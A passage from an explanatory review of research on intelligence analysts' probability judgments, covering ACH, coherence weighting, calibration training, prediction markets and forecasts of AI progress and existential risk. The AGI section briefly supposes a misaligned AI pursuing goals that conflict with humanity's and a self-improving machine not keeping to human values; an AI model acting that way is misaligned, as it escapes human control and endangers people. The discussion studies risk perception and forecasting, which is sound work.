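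The neatness of the task is a more serious limitation. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami see no reason why ACH should help with murky evidence if it fails with clear evidence, but a method for organising evidence might be most useful when there is too much of it to keep in mind. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, partly tested this by giving 227 Canadian graduates six cases about a suspect, with vague terms such as "likely" and informants of varying reliability. Participants first assigned numbers to the terms, so the researchers could check each person's conclusions against that person's own reading of the evidence. On several tests of coherence, ACH users did no better than people given no technique. They also tended to treat uninformative evidence as if it favoured one side. However, the participants were not analysts, and the cases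 were still short.

Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment they ran with Daniel Irwin, in which mock analysts gave probabilities before and after using ACH. Their judgments were less coherent afterward, and their combined judgment was less accurate. Results from outside Mandel's circle are no more encouraging. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2020), participants judging a criminal case showed no confirmation bias for ACH to correct, and they failed to apply the technique properly. The layout of the ACH matrix may also be wrong. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues found less confirmation bias among people who saw the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns, the reverse of the ACH layout.

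John Wilcox and Mandel reviewed the research on ACH in 2024 and found only six experiments, described in seven articles. They concluded that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgments and may make them worse, though parts of it might be useful. They advised agencies not to make ACH training or use compulsory. Mandel had co-written several of the studies they reviewed, so a test by researchers with no stake in the dispute would be valuable. Still, a technique that agencies have taught for two decades should have better evidence behind it, and the advice against making it compulsory seems right.

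### Making judgments add up

If an analyst's probabilities break the rules of probability, someone else can repair them without knowing anything about the subject. Suppose an analyst gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to three hypotheses, exactly one of which must be true. The sum is 1.2, which is 0.2 too much. Subtracting a third of the excess, about 0.067, from each leaves 0.43, 0.33 and 0.23, which sum to 1 apart from rounding. Of all the sets of probabilities that sum to 1, this one is closest to what the analyst said. (If the subtraction would push a probability below zero, a computer finds the closest permissible set.)

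This adjustment always reduces the squared error. If the first hypothesis is true, the total squared error falls from 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.50 to about 0.487. If the third is true, it falls from 0.90 to about 0.887. The reduction is small, but it is the same whichever hypothesis is true.

The gain was much larger for the British analysts because their sums were so far off. The adjustment cut their average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted judgments of all 50 analysts cut it to 9, 61% below the original figure. Most of the benefit from averaging came with the first three people.

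Those percentages look less impressive compared with what an analyst could have scored without using the 12 facts. The errors for two such answers can be calculated from the correct probabilities.

| Answer | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33 |
| Individual analysts, as given | 23 |
| Individual analysts, adjusted to sum to 100% | 15 |
| 25% for every tribe | 13.5 |
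| Each tribe's share of the population | 9.5 |
| All 50 analysts, adjusted and averaged | 9 |

Someone who gave every tribe 25% would have beaten the typical analyst even after the adjustment. Fifty analysts together did about as well as someone who copied out the population shares. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami noticed part of this problem, reporting that averaging random answers reduced the error about as much as averaging the analysts' answers. But averaging also brought the analysts' ranking of the tribes closer to the correct one, which it did not do for random answers, so the analysts had some real information. Adjusting and averaging the answers clearly helped, but there was a lot of error to remove, and a single artificial problem can't show how much these methods would remove from real assessments.

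### Giving coherent people more weight

An average can also give more weight to people whose probabilities needed less repair. The usual measure of incoherence, written ι, is the distance between the original and adjusted judgments:

ι = √Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where p is an original probability and y the adjusted one. For the analyst above, ι is about 0.115. One common formula then sets the person's weight at e^(−βι), where β controls how heavily incoherence counts. A perfectly coherent person always has a weight of 1.

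Suppose a second analyst gives the same three hypotheses probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which already sum to 1. The combined probability of the third hypothesis depends on β.

| β | Weight of the incoherent analyst | Combined probability of the third hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | 1 | 36.7% |
| 1 | 0.89 | 37.4% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 43.6% |
| 100 | 0.00001 | 50.0% |

Weighting people's forecasts by coherence improves the combined forecast if coherent people tend to know more, and worsens it otherwise. Someone who knows nothing can still be perfectly coherent, and get full weight, by assigning a probability of one third to each of three hypotheses.

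In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) reanalysed six experiments from two earlier studies, one with 58 participants and one with 2,858, to see when the method works. They tried β at 1, 10 and 100. In the smaller study, students judged related statements, such as that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. A student who knows the answer will easily give probabilities that fit together, so coherence is a clue to knowledge. The larger study used statistical problems, in which a correct answer has to obey the rules of probability, so coherence contributes directly to accuracy. The reanalysis supported weighting in both kinds of task, but weighting sometimes reduced accuracy, especially when β was high and nearly all the weight fell on a few people. Coherence on one task was also of limited use for predicting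 accuracy on another.

With the British analysts, weighting by coherence did slightly worse than a plain average. Everyone had the same facts, so coherence was no guide to who knew more, and the adjustment had already removed the errors in the sums. An agency would be sensible to start with the plain average of a few independent judgments. But weighting by coherence needs no record of past accuracy, only two or more logically related judgments from each person, so it could be useful for questions that will take years to resolve.

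### Whether training and feedback improve calibration

In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel tested a commercial course meant to improve analysts' judgment. Seventy Canadian analysts took the online course, which lasts three to four hours and includes repeated tests with feedback. It teaches people to compare their confidence with a bet. If they would rather bet on their answer than on a wheel that wins 80% of the time, they are more than 80% sure. It also teaches the premortem, in which people assume that their answer is wrong and think of reasons why.

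Before and after the course, the analysts answered two kinds of questions about city populations. For one kind, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true figure. For the other, they judged whether a statement comparing two cities was true and gave their confidence, from 50% to 100%. The ranges were far too narrow. Averaged over both tests, only about 56% contained the true figure. The analysts were underconfident on the true-or-false questions.

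After the course, confidence fell on both tasks. The ranges became much better calibrated, while underconfidence on the true-or-false questions got worse. Average bias across the two tasks fell from 21 points to 1, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mostly taught people to be less confident, not to judge better when confidence was warranted. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the change could have come from taking the test twice, but practice alone is unlikely to explain such a large change in the ranges. The Canadian forecasts that Mandel and Barnes scored were already underconfident, so a course like this could make such forecasts worse.

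Martin and Mandel (2025) tested feedback more directly in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, which reports two experiments with 610 and 871 people. Participants chose the larger of two cities and gave their confidence. One group received no feedback. A second group was told after each question whether the answer was right, and after each block what percentage of answers had been right. A third group received this feedback plus a score after each question, and participants in it were told after each block whether they had been over- or underconfident. The scoring rule came from Greenberg's (2018) *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration. People with a more open-minded style of thinking were better calibrated overall, but they did not improve more than others.

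These results count against one argument for accuracy tracking, that analysts would learn from their scores. Participants didn't improve even though they got faster and clearer feedback than an agency could provide, since a forecast about a coup may take a year to resolve. Feedback may still work in other settings. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) cites weather forecasters and bridge players as evidence that good calibration is possible, and argues that habit, feedback and repetition can build it. But both groups practise for years on one kind of problem, and the less skilled may drop out.

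Training that teaches people how to reason has a better record. In *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), a debiasing module of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with an untrained group over four years of geopolitical tournaments. Practice also helped. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students forecast American college football games and found modest gains from under 30 minutes of the more challenging version of their training. Mandel has also had success teaching a specific method, Bayesian reasoning with tree diagrams. As Karvetski and Mandel recount, he gave analysts eight problems, and in each they assigned probabilities to two hypotheses and then chose one. Only 53% chose the hypothesis they had called more probable every time, and brief training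 in the method raised that to 83%.

The claim that scores by themselves make analysts better now looks weak, but most of the case for keeping scores doesn't depend on it. A manager needs scores to find out whether a course works. Anyone who saw only the ranges would have thought Kelly and Mandel's course was a success. An agency can also recalibrate a unit's forecasts even if its analysts learn nothing, and it can use past scores to decide whose judgment to rely on if it has enough forecasts from each person to tell skill from luck.

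### Words against numbers

Mandel and Irwin recommend giving readers numerical probabilities, and tested the idea in a 2021 experiment with about 1,200 people. They presented probabilities as words, numbers or both, and compared readers' interpretations with an official scheme like Britain's Probability Yardstick. Numbers produced closer agreement than words alone. Adding words to the numbers, as in "likely (70%)", brought no further benefit.

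Some practitioners object that readers will mistake an analyst's numerical opinion for a statistical result. The worry is reasonable, and an experiment on whether readers recover the intended probability can't settle it, because a reader might understand 70% perfectly and still believe that a computer model produced it. The obvious remedy is to state that the figure is a judgment and explain its basis. An agency could then ask its readers where they think the numbers come from. Going back to words would hide the misunderstanding about the source and create one about the probability.

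### Replacing the techniques or adding to them

In a 2024 article, Mandel and Irwin conclude from this research that agencies should stop concentrating on reducing bias and try to improve intelligence by any means that works. They repeat Mandel's complaints about noise and one-sided warnings against bias. They also call for statistical correction, including recalibration, coherence adjustment and weighted averages, and want agencies to test it on real assessments.

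Their other proposal is human augmentation, by which they mean better sleep, exercise and nutrition for analysts, along with biometric tracking and possibly supplements such as caffeine combined with L-theanine, a compound found in green tea. They acknowledge the risks to privacy and personal freedom and call for research before adoption. Researchers have tried statistical correction on analysts' own probabilities, but nobody has tested the augmentation methods on intelligence analysis, and a gain in memory or attention may not lead to better forecasts. Mandel would rightly reject a new structured technique with so little support.

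Stebbins and colleagues are more conciliatory in their RAND paper of May 2026. They want forecasting methods to complement established tradecraft rather than replace it, and they stress that these methods fit well with scenario planning and red-team analysis, in which a group challenges the prevailing view. Analysts would write clearer questions and quantify their uncertainty within procedures they already know. This has a practical advantage in the United States, where an agency can't drop techniques that the law requires.

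Agencies might credit the old techniques with improvements that came from the new methods. To guard against this, an agency could randomly assign questions either to analysts who use forecasting methods alone or to analysts who combine them with a structured technique. Once the outcomes were known, the agency could compare the two groups' scores to see whether the structured technique had improved accuracy.

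## Comparing forecasters, from prediction markets to AI experts

The Canadian scores showed how well one unit forecast, but not whether another method would have done better on the same questions. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner, then at MITRE, attempted that comparison for American intelligence in their 2018 *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*. They compared written reports, each the consensus of experts from several agencies, with a prediction market, in which the price of a contract on an event serves as its forecast probability. The market ran on a classified network and was open only to government analysts, several hundred of whom traded regularly, using points instead of money.

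### Reports against a classified market

Stastny and Lehner drew 99 questions from 41 reports published between October 2012 and May 2014, and the market's administrators posted them for trading. Because the reports expressed their forecasts in words, five experienced analysts from outside the market converted them to probabilities. Each analyst first gave a personal forecast, then read the report and estimated the probability it implied. The analyst then made a second estimate of the report's implied probability, taking account of events since its publication, and finally updated the personal forecast.

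Inferring probabilities from the reports was hard. In a fictional example of the method, a report warns that a country is more at risk of widespread internal violence. The market question asks whether two groups will clash with at least 100 deaths in one week, so the reader has to guess how the report's writers would have judged a threshold they never mentioned. Of the 83 questions that at least two analysts answered, 22 had inferred probabilities that differed by 50 percentage points or more.

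The market's forecasts missed the outcome by 30 points on average, and the inferred forecasts missed by 42. The market could use newer information, since it usually received a question at least a month after the report came out, but Stastny and Lehner concluded that this could explain at most part of the gap. The market's lead was largest on the questions posted soonest after the report and almost disappeared on those posted more than 50 days after it. The inferred forecasts that allowed for later events were still 39 points off.

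Neither side did well compared with giving the same forecast for every question. The calibration figures imply that only 18 of the 99 events happened. Answering 0% every time would have produced a Brier score of about 0.18, and answering 18% about 0.15, while the market scored 0.188. (The comparison is approximate because the market's score gives more weight to questions that more analysts answered.) Nobody knew the 18% figure in advance, but people whose job is to write about threats might have guessed that most of them would not happen. Of the 15 events to which the market gave about a 70% chance, four happened.

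### Mandel's reanalysis and the reply

In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, Mandel (2019) reanalyzed the data and scored the five analysts' personal forecasts alongside the others.

| Forecast | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Analysts' own, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Inferred from the report | 0.252 |
| Inferred from the report and later events | 0.238 |
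| Analysts' own, after reading the report | 0.150 |

Working alone, the analysts were about as accurate as the market before they read anything. After reading, they were slightly more accurate, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.087). Stastny and Lehner had suggested that the market did better because it pooled many opinions, but these analysts matched it without pooling.

Mandel's other objection is that the inferred forecasts didn't measure the reports. Someone who has just written down a personal forecast can't easily set it aside, much as judges struggle to disregard inadmissible evidence. The analysts' own and inferred forecasts correlated at 0.52, and the analysts who did well on one also did well on the other. Mandel concluded that the study had in effect compared the market with five analysts outside it. He added that market traders choose their questions, decide when to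 update and get clear feedback, none of which report writers can count on, so even a real advantage for the market would be hard to explain. He raised these objections even though he had been recommending aggregation for years and a win for the market would have suited him.

Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, answered the point about correlation with an example. Suppose someone predicts Toronto's temperature for each month of the coming year and then copies out the predictions on a weather website. The two lists will be highly correlated because summers are hot and winters cold, even though the copying is unbiased. To remove this shared part of the correlation, they compared each analyst's inferred forecasts with that analyst's own forecasts (average correlation 0.43) and with other analysts' forecasts (0.26). They estimated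 very roughly that bias explained 12% of the variance in the inferred forecasts, which is the difference between the squares of the two correlations. The correlations varied widely between analysts, from 0.15 to 0.73.

They also rejected the idea that a report contains one correct probability. An author who writes "fair chance" may mean nothing more exact than that. Reports should therefore be judged by how readers understand them. If readers' own opinions distort the message, that is one possible reason reports do worse.

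Lehner and Stastny are right that the correlation of 0.52 is, on its own, little evidence about bias. Their second argument is also fair if the conclusion becomes that the market was more accurate than the probabilities five experienced readers inferred from the reports. An agency should care about that, because ministers also read reports and are probably less practised at it. But the analysts who wrote the reports may have had more accurate probabilities in mind than those readers inferred, and the study can't show whether they did.

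The crowd-wisdom explanation is weaker. Lehner and Stastny repeat it in their reply without addressing the analysts who matched the market on their own. The match doesn't strictly prove equal skill, because several analysts often answered the same question, so the 258 comparisons overlap. Still, anyone who credits the crowd has to explain why five individuals did as well as the market.

Mandel proposed a fairer trial, in which some analysts, alone or in small teams, would answer a set of questions by conventional methods while the market answered the same set. In one condition, the analysts would use the seven probability terms in the American directive, which researchers would convert into numbers. In another, they would use numbers from the start, so that researchers could separately measure any accuracy lost by using words. A plain average of the analysts' separate forecasts would be worth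 adding, to find out whether trading adds anything beyond averaging. Mandel thinks such trials are easy in principle and rare mainly because agencies seldom allow them.

### The claim that superforecasters beat analysts by 30%

A much-repeated claim about superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments on short-range questions, is based on the same classified market. In November 2013 David Ignatius wrote in The Washington Post that the top forecasters in a government-funded project had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to secret data. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (2017), a paper by Mellers, Baker and colleagues, including Mandel, repeated the figure as a finding about superforecasters and credited it to a study by Seth Goldstein of IARPA and others. But Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives at the forecasting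 company Good Judgment, explain that the study compared the classified market with a formula that combined survey forecasts from both ordinary forecasters and superforecasters. The formula was 34.7% more accurate over 139 questions. It gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the combined forecast away from 50%, so some of its advantage came from the arithmetic. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review by the research consultancy Arb, adds that the forecasters' own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market. Arb knew of no study that had compared superforecasters alone with the classified market. It is also unclear where Ignatius got his number, since fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when his column appeared.

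### Mandel on the risk from artificial general intelligence

These disputes all concern questions with known answers, unlike the question of how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) is to destroy humanity. Mandel takes up that question in a preprint, *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023), where he says he aims to describe how people perceive the risk, not to estimate it. He is concerned with misalignment, in which a system more capable than people pursues goals that conflict with theirs.

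People usually estimate a probability by counting how often something happened in similar cases, which statisticians call a reference class. Mandel argues that AGI has no close reference class, so both sides rely on loose analogies. One analogy is to past technologies, none of which ended humanity, and another is to less capable species, many of which went extinct after encountering humans. Counting these cases doesn't show how closely AGI resembles them.

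Mandel drew much of his data from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which Ezra Karger and colleagues reported the following year. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, 32 AI experts and 48 experts on other threats. Their median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were:

| Group | Extinction from AI | Extinction from nuclear technology |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.074% |
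| Experts on the threat in question | 3% | 0.55% |

Superforecasters and AI experts both ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction on the list, just over five times as likely as nuclear technology. But the AI experts' estimate for AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and the AI experts disagreed more among themselves than the other groups did.

His other main source was Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and July 2023, the median probability of human-machine parity by 2040 rose from 60% to 92%. Parity here means that a machine beats at least two of three graduate students in a two-hour exam. The probability that someone would solve the alignment problem before a weak form of AGI arrived fell from 10% to 5%. The expected date of an AI catastrophe moved from 2050 to 2038, but forecasters were asked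 to assume that a catastrophe would happen this century, so the earlier date doesn't mean they thought one was more likely. Some of the change may also have come from new forecasters, since the number of people answering that question grew from 93 to 121.

Mandel also compared five Metaculus questions about what would cause a global catastrophe if one occurred. The forecasts were 41% for AI, 33% for nuclear war, 27% for biotechnology, 5% for climate change or geoengineering and 3% for nanotechnology. They add up to 109%, even without natural pandemics or asteroids. This looks like the incoherence that Mandel found in analysts' judgments, but the categories may overlap. If an AI designed a lethal virus, the catastrophe might count under both AI and biotechnology, and Mandel doesn't say whether the rules allowed that. The five questions also drew different numbers of forecasters, from 160 to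 291.

Even a single group of coherent forecasters can produce medians that don't sum to 100%. Suppose one forecaster assigns 50% each to causes A and B, another to A and C, and a third to B and C. Each forecaster's numbers sum to 100%, but the median for every cause is 50%, so the three medians sum to 150%. Correcting the Metaculus figures for coherence would make sense only if the causes were mutually exclusive and the same people had answered every question.

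Mandel points out that the public and experts have similar views of the risk from AI, whereas the public fears many other technologies that experts consider safe. In a survey of 912 college graduates that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 2%, close to the AI experts' 3% and equal to the other experts' 2%. He doesn't take this as evidence that the estimates are right. He writes that both groups may have good grounds for worry or may be overestimating the risk, and that the basis for their agreement is obscure. His caution is sound, because experts and graduates read some of the same news, and the jump in the Metaculus forecasts after ChatGPT suggests how quickly one event can move many people together. The agreement also doesn't include the superforecasters, the only group in the tournament chosen for its accuracy.

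Mandel thinks too much caution about AGI could deprive humanity of a technology it needs, perhaps even to survive some other threat. But being too incautious would mean trusting that a machine able to improve itself will keep to human values, which he calls wishful thinking. He adds that even an AGI that faithfully served present goals might trap later generations who didn't share them.

### AI forecasts that have come due

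By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks: scores on three standard tests and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
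|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four AI results, so they are not independent tests. Experts overestimated progress in climate technology. They forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, while superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, and AI happened to progress fast.

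Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual and possibly a little more accurate than the no-change rule, but not more accurate than the trend rule.

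Mandel had helped to produce a similar result for social scientists as one of many contributors to "Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change", a 2023 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Teams received past data on topics such as political polarization, life satisfaction and racial bias in the United States, and forecast each month of the following year. On average, they were no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject, used simpler models and relied on past data.

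Forecasters with a strong interest in AI have done better on AI benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts made around the end of 2024 by 421 people, most of whom had some experience in the field. For a very difficult mathematics test, the median forecast was 40% and the best AI score was 40.7%. The forecasters were less accurate about revenue. They expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion.

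The most recent figures come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May. Its definition of AGI is far more demanding than the Metaculus exam. A system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI existed. If so, they expected it by 2050 and 2047 respectively. Comparing those dates with Mandel's 92% can't show that people have changed their minds, because the two questions are about different machines.

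One of the survey's forecasts soon looked too low. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that an AI can complete with 80% success. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and experts and superforecasters expected it to reach about 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos.

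### From short-range accuracy to extinction

Nobody will be able to score the extinction forecasts in the ordinary way. If humanity dies out, no one will be left to score them. If it survives to 2100, the lower forecast will get the better score, whether or not it was more reasonable. Survival would be very weak evidence for the lower forecast, since a 3% chance of extinction already implies a 97% chance of survival, and a 0.38% chance implies 99.62%.

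A good short-range record shows that a person can turn evidence into sensible probabilities, and it can test the early steps of a longer argument. An extinction estimate combines at least three judgments: whether AGI arrives, whether people lose control of it and whether that kills everyone. Benchmark forecasts bear mainly on the first. If the superforecasters had put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 50% and now considered it certain, with their other judgments unchanged, their estimate of extinction would double to 0.76%, a quarter of the AI experts' figure. Those other judgments might also change, since faster progress leaves less time to solve the alignment problem, but mathematics scores don't measure how much that adds to the risk.

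Accuracy in the tournament doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks. Part of the reason may be that the questions measured skill poorly. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and almost anyone can get those right. In the Epoch AI survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were about as accurate on the year's questions as people who expected it later.

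More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. If he has, the experts will have given the correct outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did, but if he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given it only slightly more than the experts did, 99% against 91%.
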